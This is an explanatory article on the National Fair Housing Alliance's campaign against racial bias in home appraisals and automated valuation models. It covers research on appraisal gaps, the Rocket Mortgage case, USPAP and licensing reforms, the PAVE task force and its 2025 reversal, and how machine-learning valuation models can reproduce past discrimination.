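# The National Fair Housing Alliance on appraisal bias and automated home valuation

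## How homes are valued for mortgages, and the evidence of racial gaps

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is a US civil rights organization and the trade association of the country's fair housing groups. It campaigns against racial bias in home valuations by appraisers and computer models. In *Building Capacity*, its executive vice president, Bailey (2025), told Congress that the NFHA represents more than 200 local nonprofit agencies and that appraisal discrimination still reduces the wealth of households of color.

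A mortgage lender limits the loan to a share of the home's value because it may have to sell the home to recover its money if the borrower stops paying. For most home purchases, that value comes from an appraisal, a licensed or certified appraiser's written opinion of what the property is worth. Congress set the framework for regulating appraisals in a 1989 law known as FIRREA, after the savings and loan crisis, and appraisers must follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). The lender picks the appraiser, often through an appraisal management company, and usually passes the fee on to the borrower.

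### From comparable sales to a loan amount

Appraisers mostly work from recent sales of similar homes. The appraiser gathers facts about the house, usually on a visit, and chooses comparable properties ("comps") by location, age, condition and date of sale. The appraiser then adjusts each comp's sale price by a dollar amount for every difference between it and the house, and weighs the adjusted prices to reach one figure. This account of the steps comes from *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, a 2024 paper by Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

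Appraisers have no formula for the last step, and the earlier steps also leave much to their judgment. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require at least three closed sales. The average report uses about five comparable sales, less than a mile away, with adjustments totaling nearly 10 percent of the price. Nearly every appraiser also knows what the buyer has agreed to pay. In the FHFA economists' data, 28.6 percent of appraisals matched the contract price exactly, 63.1 percent were above it and only 8.3 percent were below.

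Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a home, with $80,000 (20 percent) in cash and a $320,000 loan. The appraiser finds three comparable sales with adjusted prices of $376,000, $381,000 and $401,000. An appraiser who gives the most weight to the third can support the contract price, but one who gives the most weight to the other two might report $380,000. Lenders must use the lower of the price and the appraisal, so an 80 percent loan would then be only $304,000. The seller still wants $400,000, so the buyer would need $96,000 in cash, $16,000 more than planned. The buyer could instead keep the $320,000 loan, but it would equal 84 percent of the appraised value, and loans above 80 percent generally require mortgage insurance.

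The seller might also agree to a lower price. In *Appraising the Appraisal*, Williamson and Palim (2022) cite research by their colleagues at Fannie Mae finding that buyers and sellers renegotiate the price after more than half of low appraisals. A low appraisal can therefore save the buyer money at the seller's expense, or it can end the sale. A refinance has no contract price and no seller to bargain with, so the appraisal alone sets the value, and a low one can raise the cost of the loan or end the application. In a purchase or a refinance, the borrower can request a reconsideration of value, which asks the appraiser to review the figure in light of errors or better evidence.

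An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's value from data on properties and sales. Lenders use AVMs for some home equity loans and to check appraisals, and Freddie Mac uses models to help decide which loans can go ahead without an appraisal. Williamson and Palim explain that Fannie Mae runs an AVM when a loan is made to spot appraisals that look too high or too low, and uses a separate machine-learning model to manage the loans it already holds.

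### What the law forbids

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, and its section 805 explicitly covers appraising. Appraisers may consider any factor except race and the Act's other protected characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction, including the valuation. Under these laws, a lender can be held responsible for relying on someone else's biased appraisal, though lenders dispute how far that responsibility goes.

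Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, directly or through a proxy. An appraiser who ignores the closest comparable sales because the owner is Black is doing this. An appraiser with no hostility toward anyone is also doing it if they value a house lower because they expect the neighbors' race to reduce its resale price.

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group caused by a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent, but must show that the practice causes the disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015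 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, though the Trump administration moved in 2025 to drop the theory from federal enforcement.

Time adjustments show how this might work for appraisals. When prices are rising, the price of a comparable home sold nine months ago understates today's value unless the appraiser adjusts it upward. FHFA's *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments* uses a 5 percent sample of appraisals from mid-2018 to the end of 2021 to test whether uneven use of this adjustment accounts for part of the racial disparity in low appraisals. Grodzicki and colleagues cite the research as evidence that appraisers adjust too rarely, and by too little, in majority-Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. A lender that leaves the adjustment to each appraiser has a neutral policy, but requiring all appraisers to apply a local price index might be a less discriminatory alternative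 if it kept valuations at least as accurate.

### Appraisals below the contract price

Most of the evidence on purchases comes from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset (UAD), the standardized appraisal records that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collect. It includes appraisals for sales that fell through, which a study of completed loans would miss. Some of those sales may have failed because the appraisal was low. Researchers measure how often appraisals come in below the contract price. The appraisal gap is the difference in that rate between groups or neighborhoods.

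Freddie Mac's researchers reported in 2021 that low appraisals were more common in census tracts with high concentrations of Black and Latino residents than in predominantly white tracts, according to *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024). Their analysis was descriptive and used appraisals from 2015 to 2020. A gap remained after Freddie Mac added a statistical model with controls in a 2022 follow-up.

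FHFA did a similar analysis in August 2023, using 25.9 million purchase appraisals from the start of 2013 to March 2023. Real Estate News' *Appraisal fairness improving reversing a decade long trend* (2023) identifies the author as Anju Vajja, a research officer at the agency. Vajja compared the years before the federal PAVE task force on appraisal bias was formed in June 2021 with the year after it released its action plan in March 2022. The table takes the earlier rates from MReport and the later ones from Real Estate News. It uses the tract categories that Liles describes for FHFA's data in *Exploring Appraisal Bias Using UAD Aggregate Statistics*.

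| Share of purchase appraisals below contract price | Before the task force | After the action plan |
|---|---|---|
| White tracts (up to 50% minority residents) | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Minority tracts (50–80%) | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| High-minority tracts (over 80%) | 16.1% | 14.1% |

The gap in the rate of low appraisals between white and minority tracts fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.9, and the gap between white and high-minority tracts fell from 8.7 to 4.8. About three quarters of the first drop, and half of the second, happened because low appraisals became more common in white tracts. A homeowner in a minority tract was only slightly less likely to get a low appraisal than before.

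FHFA's *Have Property Valuation Inequalities Diminished in Black and Hispanic/Latino Neighborhoods?* extends the figures through the end of 2023. The gap for majority-Black tracts fell from 6.0 points before the task force to 3.8 after the plan, and the gap for majority-Hispanic tracts fell from 8.3 to 5.1. Under Vajja's categories, both gaps had widened slightly since the 2023 analysis, to 3.1 and 5.1 points. The agency's analysts do not claim that the task force caused the drop. They also warn that the rates are raw, with no controls, and cover only conventional loans, and that a contract price is not always the market value. Sometimes a buyer has agreed to pay too much, and catching that is part of the appraiser's job. Rates like these cannot show whether a particular appraiser did anything wrong.

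Grodzicki and colleagues studied 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019 in 45,608 tracts. They gave each appraiser an anonymous identifier so that they could compare the same person's work in different neighborhoods. With controls only for place and date, each additional percentage point of Black residents in a tract was associated with a 0.107-point increase in the chance of a low appraisal. At that rate, the chance would be about 5.4 points higher in a tract where half the residents are Black than in one with no Black residents, a difference equal to about 65 percent of the average rate of 8.26 percent.

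They then controlled for the house, the comparable sales, the local market, the appraiser, and the neighborhood's income, education, home ownership, public assistance and air quality. The coefficient fell to 0.038, which means a low appraisal was 23 percent more likely in a tract where half the residents are Black. Neighborhood characteristics accounted for a little over half of the drop. Differences between appraisers accounted for more than a quarter, so part of the raw gap comes from which appraisers work in which areas.

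An appraiser may know that a neighborhood is declining in a way the data don't record, and controls can't account for that. To address this, the economists used the Black share of each tract's population in 1970 as an instrumental variable. They predicted today's share from the 1970 share and kept only the predicted part, reasoning that recent, unrecorded changes in a neighborhood should be unrelated to who lived there almost half a century earlier. The coefficient fell again, to 0.022, or a 13 percent increase. Their assumption is debatable because neighborhoods that were heavily Black in 1970 had been through redlining, and some of its effects may well persist beyond what the model controls for.

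The effect of race was statistically indistinguishable from zero when appraisers worked in a tract where they had worked before, and also in tracts with many recent appraisals. More experience elsewhere made almost no difference. The economists take this as a sign of statistical discrimination rather than dislike. In their interpretation, appraisers who know little about an area use its racial makeup in place of the information they lack. That would still be disparate treatment if an appraiser did it knowingly. But the study describes an average over millions of reports, so it cannot show what any one appraiser had in mind.

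Jackson, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, matched purchase appraisals from mid-2018 through 2020 to federal mortgage application records to compare appraisals by the buyer's race. In majority-minority neighborhoods, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to get a low appraisal. Elsewhere, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than white buyers of similar homes to get one. It is hard to see how widespread personal prejudice against buyers would produce both results. Jackson says the disparities he found are not evidence of discrimination. He mentions appraisers' unfamiliarity with an area as one possible cause, because their offices are far more concentrated in white tracts than the homes they value. A low appraisal more than doubled the chance that the lender would reject the application, and Black and Hispanic applicants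 were the least likely to recover from one.

### Refinances and whole neighborhoods

An appraiser may never meet the buyer in a purchase but often meets the owner in a refinance, which makes it easier for personal bias to affect the valuation. Because a refinance has no contract price to compare with the appraisal, Williamson and Palim compared each of 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with the estimates of Fannie Mae's two AVMs.

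The typical differences were small. Measured against the first model, the median appraisal for Black owners was 0.25 percent low in majority-Black neighborhoods and 0.58 percent low in majority-white ones. For white owners, it was 1.84 percent high in majority-Black neighborhoods and 0.42 percent high in majority-white ones. Appraisals at least 10 percent below the model were about equally common for both groups, but in majority-Black neighborhoods, 23 percent of white owners' homes were appraised at least 10 percent above the model, compared with 13 percent of Black owners' homes. Appraisers used comparable sales from outside the immediate area in a larger share of the white owners' overvalued cases. Williamson and Palim say gentrification could also explain the results, which they call indicative of possible bias but not conclusive.

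This is probably the best evidence against the idea that appraisers routinely undervalue Black owners' homes, but it depends on the AVMs being neutral. Fannie Mae built them from its own database of 54 million appraisals. If past appraisals undervalued Black neighborhoods, the models could have learned the same error, and the comparison would miss it. A similar comparison by Ambrose and colleagues, which Jackson considers much more rigorous, did find that appraisals were systematically lower relative to AVM estimates for Black and Hispanic owners than for white owners of comparable homes.

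Other studies examine why homes in Black and Latino neighborhoods are worth less to begin with. The sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn used FHFA's public statistics, drawn from 47.3 million appraisals between 2013 and mid-2022. They estimated a $371,000 gap between similar homes in white neighborhoods and in communities of color, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Government Data Shows Growing Racial Gap In Appraisals*. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that homes in Black neighborhoods had lower values even after accounting for several features of the home and the area. They used asking prices and owners' estimates, Jackson notes.

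These gaps are too large for appraisers' judgment to be the main cause. More than nine in ten purchase appraisals match or exceed the agreed price, and the typical low one falls short by less than 5 percent. The neighborhood studies mostly measure what buyers will pay. Howell and Korver-Glenn criticize the appraisal method itself, arguing that basing each valuation on past sales carries old inequality forward even when appraisers follow every rule.

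### Income, education and credit as the explanation

The main opposing research comes from the Housing Center of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, and its directors Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter. They argue that differences in home values and appraisals come from socioeconomic status and borrowers' creditworthiness, not race. They say white communities of similar status show similar disparities. In 2023 they tested this on individual appraisal records from the UAD. According to MReport, they found that the gap in low appraisals came almost entirely from where people live, and that people of color and white people in the same area received low appraisals at nearly the same rate.

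The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted this view in July 2025, when it ended policies that came from the PAVE task force. HUD (2025) cited AEI's data to argue that education, average credit scores and family formation are more likely causes of the differences than race. It also said it would continue to enforce both civil rights laws.

AEI is right about much of this. Grodzicki and colleagues' controls removed 64 percent of the raw association, mostly through neighborhood characteristics. The raw gap therefore overstates the size of appraisal bias. But a third of the association remained after controlling for income and education. The FHFA economists did not control for credit scores or family structure, so they have not tested HUD's full list. It is not obvious, though, why neighbors' credit scores should lower an appraisal below the price a buyer has already agreed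 to pay.

Pinto and Peter offer one mechanism, seller concessions. Some sellers give part of the price back to the buyer, for example to cover closing costs, which inflates the contract price and makes an accurate appraisal look low. Jackson subtracted every concession from the price before counting low appraisals, and the gap between neighborhoods remained.

The comparison within areas has a different weakness. If appraisers mark down a whole neighborhood because of its racial makeup, its white residents get low appraisals too, and comparing neighbors will not detect the bias. AEI's finding is therefore evidence against bias toward individual borrowers, but much weaker evidence against bias toward places. Jackson's results conflict with it even on individual borrowers, since he found large differences between buyers inside majority-minority neighborhoods. The two sides are also partly answering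 different legal questions. Disparate treatment concerns whether race itself affects the appraisal, while disparate impact concerns whether a practice that harms one group more has a good enough justification. A correlation with income does not settle the second question.

### The Rocket Mortgage case

In a case about a single appraisal, a court can examine which comparable sales the appraiser chose and why, details that average valuation gaps don't show. The Justice Department's suit against Rocket Mortgage, filed in Colorado in October 2024, concerns one refinance, which Francesca Cheroutes, a Black homeowner in the Denver area, applied for in January 2021. Rocket hired an appraisal management company, Solidifi, and the job went to Maksym Mykhailyna of Maverick Appraisal Group, who valued the house at $640,000. An appraisal for an earlier Rocket loan, less than a year before, had been $220,000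 higher. According to Baynes (2026), in *Rocket and DOJ may be poised to settle appraisal bias suit*, the government alleges that Mykhailyna passed over comparable sales in Cheroutes's predominantly white neighborhood and used homes farther away in a predominantly Black one.

Cheroutes told Rocket why the figure looked discriminatory. According to the Justice Department's complaint (2024), Rocket replied that she could go ahead with that appraisal or lose the application, and it canceled the application when she kept objecting. She complained to Colorado's civil rights agency in April 2021, and HUD took up the matter that June. According to HUD's charge, her claims against Rocket included retaliation under section 818 of the Fair Housing Act.

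Rocket calls the case baseless. It says that an independent appraiser, hired through an unaffiliated company, set the value. It also sued HUD, arguing that federal policy told lenders not to interfere with appraisers' judgment but held them responsible for the result. This argument has some merit, since the arm's-length rules exist to stop lenders from pressing for inflated values. The Colorado judge nevertheless refused to dismiss the government's case in September 2025. *Rocket Mortgage Can't Defeat DOJ's Racial Bias Suit* (Perera, 2025) reports that the judge found Rocket could have asked for a correction of the appraisal. Rocket's own suit ended in March 2026, when a federal judge ruled that HUD had made it moot by withdrawing the policies in question.

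Baynes reports that Colorado regulators revoked Mykhailyna's license in 2025 and imposed a $97,500 fine because the company had unlicensed people abroad complete appraisals and put credentialed appraisers' signatures on them. That finding does not establish that the Cheroutes appraisal was racially biased, and no court has ruled on whether it was.

The Justice Department continued the suit after the change of administration. In early August 2026 the two sides told the court they saw a "reasonable prospect" of settling all or part of it, and the department asked to pause the deadlines, according to Law360's *DOJ, Rocket Mortgage See 'Reasonable' Chance To Settle*. *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* (Martinez, 2026) noted that neither side suggested a deal was imminent.

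## NFHA's proposals for appraisal reform and its dealings with the PAVE task force

The Appraisal Foundation, a private nonprofit, writes the rules that US appraisers follow. Its Board of Trustees raises money and appoints two other boards. The Appraisal Standards Board writes the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), and the Appraiser Qualifications Board sets the minimum education, experience and exams for a license. States must adopt these minimums, and state agencies license and discipline appraisers. The Appraisal Subcommittee, a federal agency that Congress created in 1989, supervises the states and monitors the Foundation but has no enforcement power over it.

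In May 2021 the Subcommittee approved an outside review of whether USPAP and the licensing criteria encourage bias. A consortium of the National Fair Housing Alliance, the civil rights firm Dane Law, and the Christensen Law Firm, which mostly represents valuation businesses, conducted the review and published *Identifying Bias and Barriers, Promoting Equity* in January 2022. The consortium read the standards, licensing criteria and training courses, and interviewed appraisal and mortgage industry groups, fair housing groups and researchers. This legal and policy review did not test whether any particular rule changes the values appraisers report, and its evidence of bias came from other people's studies and news accounts.

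### Who chooses the rule-writers

The Foundation's bylaws at the time required appraisers to hold a majority of the trustees' seats. An organization could appoint a trustee if two thirds of the board elected it as a sponsor and it paid a $2,500 application fee plus a donation of $3,000 or $7,500. Sixty nonprofit and government organizations on an advisory council shared a single appointment, and the consortium found no consumer advocates among them. The bylaws did reserve at least one other seat for someone from a consumer group. Until shortly before the review, every member of the two rule-writing boards was a practicing appraiser.

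The consortium argues that this lets bias through indirectly. Trustees from the industry pick rule-writers from the industry, and neither board has to consider how a rule affects borrowers. Interviewees said the boards were reluctant to consult outside experts and often spent their revisions on small details. Appraisal organizations, not just advocates, largely agreed that the boards needed more outside voices. But the consortium had no evidence that adding advocates to the boards would make appraisals fairer.

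The NFHA proposed ending the appraiser majority and the donations, and giving civil rights and consumer groups as many appointments as the industry and a third of the seats on the two rule-writing boards. It also wanted USPAP, which cost $80 a copy, to be free. The Foundation had decided to put the main real estate standards online, but its fair housing guidance stayed behind the paywall. In *Hearing on Appraisal Bias and Regulatory Reform*, the NFHA's general counsel, Williams (2023), told the Subcommittee that sponsors were still paying for seats and that publications were the Foundation's largest source of revenue.

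The Foundation's legal authority is also uncertain. Under FIRREA, federal bank regulators must require appraisals that follow the Foundation's standards, but the law never expressly gives the Foundation power to make rules. It also covers only "federally related transactions," which exclude the many mortgages that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. If a court treated the Foundation as a federal agency, the Foundation might have to follow federal procedures for public notice and comment. If not, the court might ask whether Congress had improperly given a private body government power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for their whole industry, though later courts have accepted private rule-writing under close government control. The consortium recommended further legal review and did not claim that USPAP was invalid.

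### A clear ban on discrimination

USPAP's Ethics Rule prohibited appraisers from relying on "unsupported conclusions" about race and other characteristics, which an appraiser could take to mean that supported conclusions were acceptable. Suppose homes in a mostly Black neighborhood have sold for less than similar homes across a main road. An appraiser is allowed to use those prices, but might also treat them as support for valuing a house lower because of its neighbors' race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids regardless of sale prices.

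The profession used to teach this reasoning openly. In 1973, five years after the Act, a course from the American Institute of Real Estate Appraisers taught that a homogeneous population helps keep values stable. The Justice Department sued in 1976, and the institute agreed in a settlement to declare such reasoning improper.

In August 2021 the Standards Board proposed a comment that would still have allowed some supported conclusions if the law did not preclude them and a credible appraisal required them. The consortium wanted USPAP to state plainly that discrimination is prohibited. One of its models was a November 2021 letter to lenders in which the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of HUD that insures mortgages, barred appraisers from basing any part of an appraisal on the race of a home's owners, occupants or neighbors. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, California and Minnesota had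 similar bans, so many home appraisers already worked under a clear prohibition. The gap in USPAP mattered more for training and for state boards, which discipline appraisers under USPAP.

Eight federal agencies made the same objection to the Standards Board on February 4, 2022, writing that the legal ban is not limited to unsupported conclusions. In July the board published a new draft that dropped the disputed wording and prohibited discrimination outright. In a September letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) and other advocacy groups strongly supported the draft but asked for changes. The draft defined a proxy as a characteristic that an appraiser "intentionally" uses in place of a protected one, and the groups wanted "intentionally" deleted because a plaintiff does not have to show conscious intent. They also wanted the rule to explicitly cover the race of neighbors, which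 would protect a white owner in a majority-Black neighborhood, and to specifically prohibit letting race influence the choice of comparable sales.

The board was on its fifth draft by March 2023. The edition of USPAP that took effect on January 1, 2024, added a nondiscrimination section to the Ethics Rule. Appraisers must know the antidiscrimination laws that apply to their work and must not violate them or contribute to a violation. In residential assignments, they may not base a value even partly on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability or familial status. The board put much of its explanation of these laws in advisory opinions, which are not binding.

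This is the clearest case of a proposal from the 2022 report becoming a rule. But the Standards Board had begun revising the language before the report came out, and the agencies that enforce the law called for the same change. The documents show that the NFHA argued for the change early and in detail, but not that its arguments decided the outcome.

### Judgment in choosing comparable sales

A ban does little about choices that an appraiser never connects with race. USPAP requires appraisers to analyze comparable sales but gives little guidance on which ones to choose, where a neighborhood ends or how large an adjustment should be. The consortium compared this discretion with mortgage pricing before lenders tightened their controls. In a 2011 case against Countrywide, the Justice Department alleged that the lender set a base price from objective credit factors and then let loan officers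 raise it. According to the complaint, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more for reasons unrelated to risk.

In *Devalued, Denied, and Disrespected*, NFHA president Rice (2022) gave Congress examples from the sociologist Elizabeth Korver-Glenn's interviews with appraisers. One said that white homeowners would see an "influx of minorities" as negative and leave, which would lower values. Another thought that a Black and Latino neighborhood did not compete with other areas because its demographics were different. Rice interpreted these appraisers as believing that their job was to reflect the market's prejudice and that they were not adding their own. A few interviews cannot show how common this belief is, but they show how an appraiser could discriminate while trying to be accurate.

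It is hard to write a rule for choosing comparable sales. The consortium considered it a likely violation for appraisers to look farther away for them when the owner is Black than when the owner is white. Rice also objected to using only nearby sales in neighborhoods of color, because past discrimination had lowered those prices. A rule requiring nearby sales would help prevent the unequal searches but perpetuate the lowered prices. Using sales from a more expensive white neighborhood could produce a value above what the lender would recover by selling the house. The consortium did not resolve this conflict. It asked the Standards Board to review each discretionary step and add guidance, and asked lenders to monitor results, for example by tracking how often each appraiser's values fall below the contract price in different neighborhoods. According to Williams, the board had not proposed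 any such guidance by May 2023.

### Training and entry to the profession

Until 2022, the national licensing criteria required no fair housing training. The Qualifications Board then made "Valuation Bias, Fair Housing, and/or Equal Opportunity" a compulsory topic in the introductory course. The "and/or" apparently let a school leave out fair housing law, and appraisers who already had licenses did not have to take the course.

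The Foundation had also added a fair housing module to the seven-hour course that appraisers take every two years. The NFHA and its partners found that the module misstated the law. It distinguished between intentional and unintentional bias instead of between disparate treatment and disparate impact, and it dwelt on perceptions and appraisers' reputations. An appraiser who learned from it that only deliberate bias is illegal could unknowingly break the law. The consortium wanted accurate training, prepared with civil rights experts, for every new appraiser and at every renewal.

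By May 2023 the Foundation had replaced the module. Williams agreed that the new text was accurate but said it had too much legal jargon to work as training. He also said that appraisers who had taken the old version received no correction. In March 2023 the Qualifications Board declined to adopt a draft training requirement, but it later adopted one that took effect on January 1, 2026. New appraisers must take an eight-hour course, and those already licensed must take regular classes. The requirement largely meets the consortium's request, though the 2022 report offered little evidence that such courses change valuations.

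The consortium also criticized how people become appraisers. In federal labor statistics, 96.5 percent of property appraisers and assessors were white and 2.3 percent were Black. A certified residential appraiser needed a college degree or an equivalent, 200 hours of classes and 1,500 hours of supervised work. Candidates then had to pass an exam, which only 55 to 65 percent did on the first attempt.

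Nearly every interviewee said the supervised hours were the biggest obstacle. A supervisor gives up time and part of the fee to train someone who will soon compete for the same clients, so many agree only as a favor to a relative or friend. In a profession that is almost entirely white, this keeps out people who don't already know an appraiser. The consortium suggested replacing the hours with a more practical exam and cutting the license levels to two, one residential and one general. An online alternative to the hours, using simulated appraisals, had won approval, but no courses were available yet.

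The consortium expected a more diverse profession to produce fewer biased valuations, but did not cite a study showing that it would. FHFA economists found that the racial gap disappeared where appraisers had worked before, which gives some indirect support if recruits from more places would know more neighborhoods. Easier entry could leave new appraisers less prepared if supervised work teaches things that an exam cannot test, though several appraisers told the consortium that they had been ready to work alone well before they completed their hours.

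### Data and reconsideration of value

In 2022 outside researchers could not use the individual appraisal records in the UAD. Almost all industry groups, researchers and fair housing groups wanted access. Lenders also had no national database of complaints, so a lender with one suspicious appraisal could not find out whether other lenders had complained about the same appraiser. The consortium recommended releasing suitable parts of the appraisal data and creating a public complaint database.

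FHFA has since published aggregate statistics, but they cannot show which comparable sales an appraiser passed over in a particular case. Williams therefore asked for loan-level records in 2023. These would be much more useful for finding bias, but harder to publish without revealing whose homes they describe.

A borrower who suspects bias has to start by requesting a reconsideration of value. In 2022 no general federal rule governed how lenders or appraisers handled these requests. The original appraiser usually decided whether the appraisal was wrong, and some borrowers were told only that the appraiser's opinion "stands." Suing for negligence seldom helped, because appraisers generally owe a duty only to the intended users named in their reports, and they rarely name the borrower. In a 2018 California case, an appraiser mistook a manufactured home for a more valuable modular one. The buyers,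 who said they had relied on the inflated figure, lost because they were not intended users. The consortium wanted USPAP to require appraisers to name mortgage borrowers as intended users.

Several interviewees recommended the Department of Veterans Affairs' procedure, known as Tidewater, as a model for reconsiderations. An appraiser who expects to value a home below its sale price must first tell the borrower's representative, who can send evidence such as other sales. If the evidence does not change the value, the appraiser must explain why in the report. The veteran can then ask the department's staff to review the appraisal, which they have five business days to do. This improves on an ordinary reconsideration because the borrower can respond before the value is final, receives reasons and can appeal to someone other than the appraiser.

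Lenders were open to reconsidering appraisals at borrowers' request. The American Bankers Association's *The Appraisal Subcommittee's Third Public Hearing on Appraisal Bias* supports letting all residential borrowers make such requests. In 2024 the FHA set requirements for its lenders, and the bank regulators issued guidance on handling these requests. The consortium had called for such standards, as had much of the industry.

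### An outside advocate

President Biden launched the PAVE task force in June 2021, a few weeks after the Subcommittee approved its own review. The task force had 13 members, including HUD, the Justice Department, the bank regulators and the Subcommittee. The NFHA was not a member, but according to the 2022 report, the consortium shared its findings with the task force.

PAVE released its Action Plan on March 23, 2022. Six days later, Rice testified to the House Financial Services Committee and cited pages where the plan and the consortium's report matched on governance, barriers to entry and data. The agencies had promised to share appraisal data with each other and to study a public database. The plan also covered AVMs, and the NFHA later filed comments on them. The plan and the report overlap substantially, but other groups had asked for many of the same things. The documents show that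 the task force had the consortium's findings, but they don't show which commitments came from those findings.

Rice also asked Congress for more than the consortium had proposed. A draft bill from the committee's chair, Maxine Waters, would have turned the Appraisal Subcommittee into a Federal Valuation Agency with power to write both USPAP and the licensing criteria. Rice supported it because a federal agency would have to publish its proposals, follow conflict-of-interest rules and answer to Congress. The witness list for the House Financial Services Committee's *Devalued, Denied, and Disrespected* (2022) shows that the presidents of the Appraisal Foundation and the Appraisal Institute, the largest professional association of appraisers, were on the same panel. Congress did not pass the bill. The NFHA and other advocates kept arguing for moving rule-writing to the Subcommittee, and they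 said in the NFHA's *Leading Civil Rights and Consumer Advocates Urge Congress to Enact Meaningful Appraisal Reform* that any other approach would be ineffective.

The Subcommittee had become a sympathetic audience. Zixta Martinez, deputy director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), became its chair in March 2022. In *Deputy Director Martinez's Prepared Remarks at the National Fair Housing Alliance Event*, she praised the consortium's report and encouraged listeners to read it. The Subcommittee then held four hearings on appraisal bias between January 2023 and February 2024. The CFPB's *ASC hearing addresses appraisal bias, highlights deficiencies with The Appraisal Foundation* lists the Foundation's president among the witnesses at the last hearing. This attention did not give the Subcommittee any new power over the Foundation.

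Appraisers objected to the idea that they had done nothing. The Appraisal Institute's president, Steinley (2023), told the first hearing in *Written Testimony of Craig Steinley* that the profession had already taken effective action, and he offered suggestions for regulators and the mortgage industry. His claim had some basis, since the Foundation had begun its diversity work in 2020, before PAVE existed, and was working with the National Urban League, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to recruit appraisers. The consortium acknowledged these efforts, but it mainly criticized the rules, which recruitment does not change.

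### The reversal in 2025

In March 2024, two years after the Action Plan, the NFHA called on the agencies to finish the work. Under the next administration, HUD withdrew three FHA letters to lenders in 2025, and PAVE ended that July. One of the letters was the 2021 nondiscrimination policy that the consortium had presented as a model for USPAP. The other two, from 2024, set out the FHA's reconsideration process and its start date.

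HUD relied on the American Enterprise Institute's socioeconomic explanation of the gaps. Even if that explanation is right about neighborhood averages, it is a weak reason for withdrawing a reconsideration process, which helps any borrower whose appraisal contains an error. NFHA kept making its case in testimony to Congress that year.

The Fair Housing Act and USPAP's new Ethics Rule still prohibit appraisers from discriminating, even after the withdrawal. But the episode weakens the case for a Federal Valuation Agency. HUD dropped its policy within months of a change of president, while the private Standards Board, which the NFHA had criticized as unaccountable, kept its ban on discrimination in place.

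Senator Raphael Warnock's Appraisal Modernization Act and the broader 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act of 2026 have since brought appraisal data and reconsideration of value back before Congress. Their usefulness to the NFHA depends on the details. Aggregate statistics would add little to what FHFA already publishes, while loan-level records would let researchers examine the choice of comparable sales. A right to request a reconsideration would be much less useful if the original appraiser could still refuse without giving reasons.

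## How automated valuations can discriminate, and NFHA's case for a nondiscrimination standard

An appraiser picks a few comparable sales for each home. An automated valuation model (AVM) applies one formula to every home, so a flaw in the formula can affect thousands of valuations. A simple version might be:

log(price) = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × condition + b₃ × neighborhood

The developer supplies records of past sales, and a computer finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that bring the formula's estimates closest to what buyers paid, usually by minimizing the average squared error. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the price, each feature changes the estimate by a percentage.

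Suppose "neighborhood" is 1 for homes on one side of a main road and 0 for homes on the other, and the computer sets b₃ at −0.15. Since e^(−0.15) is about 0.86, a home on the first side gets an estimate about 14 percent lower than an identical home across the road, or $258,000 instead of $300,000. The computer derives this discount from past sales, regardless of why buyers paid less, and no one has to choose it.

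Mortgage companies mostly keep their models private, so the best public descriptions come from tax assessors, who also estimate market values. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The model builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the same feature can affect its estimates more in one place than another. Its inputs include data on the building, its location and the market, as well as census data about the residents. The researchers' version explained 89 percent of the variation in prices among sales not used to train it.

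### Where bias can enter

Past prices are the most obvious source of discrimination. Using 2018 sales in Atlanta and the federal redlining maps of the 1930s, *To Err Is Automated* estimates that prices in formerly redlined neighborhoods were 49.3 percent lower, holding other factors constant. An AVM trained on those sales would reproduce the gap, and would predict sale prices more accurately by doing so. Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* likewise argues that even a model that predicted every sale price perfectly would carry past discrimination into its estimates. A lender could reply that it needs to know what the house would sell for, which is what the model estimates. Better statistics cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides want the model to measure different things.

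Leaving race out of the formula doesn't remove information about race. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, trained six kinds of model on 232,057 homes in San Antonio without giving them the race or ethnicity of residents. They tested whether the predictions still differed between neighborhoods by race and ethnicity, both overall and among homes with the same actual outcome. All the models showed some bias, though the amount depended on the model and on how the researchers grouped the neighborhoods. One of the more biased models relied heavily on local unemployment and the share of homes rented, both of which correlate with race. The models predicted yearly changes in the county appraisal district's values, not sale prices, and only 5,893 of the homes were in majority-Black tracts. The study therefore suggests that proxies can matter,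 but it is weaker evidence of how much they matter in mortgage lending.

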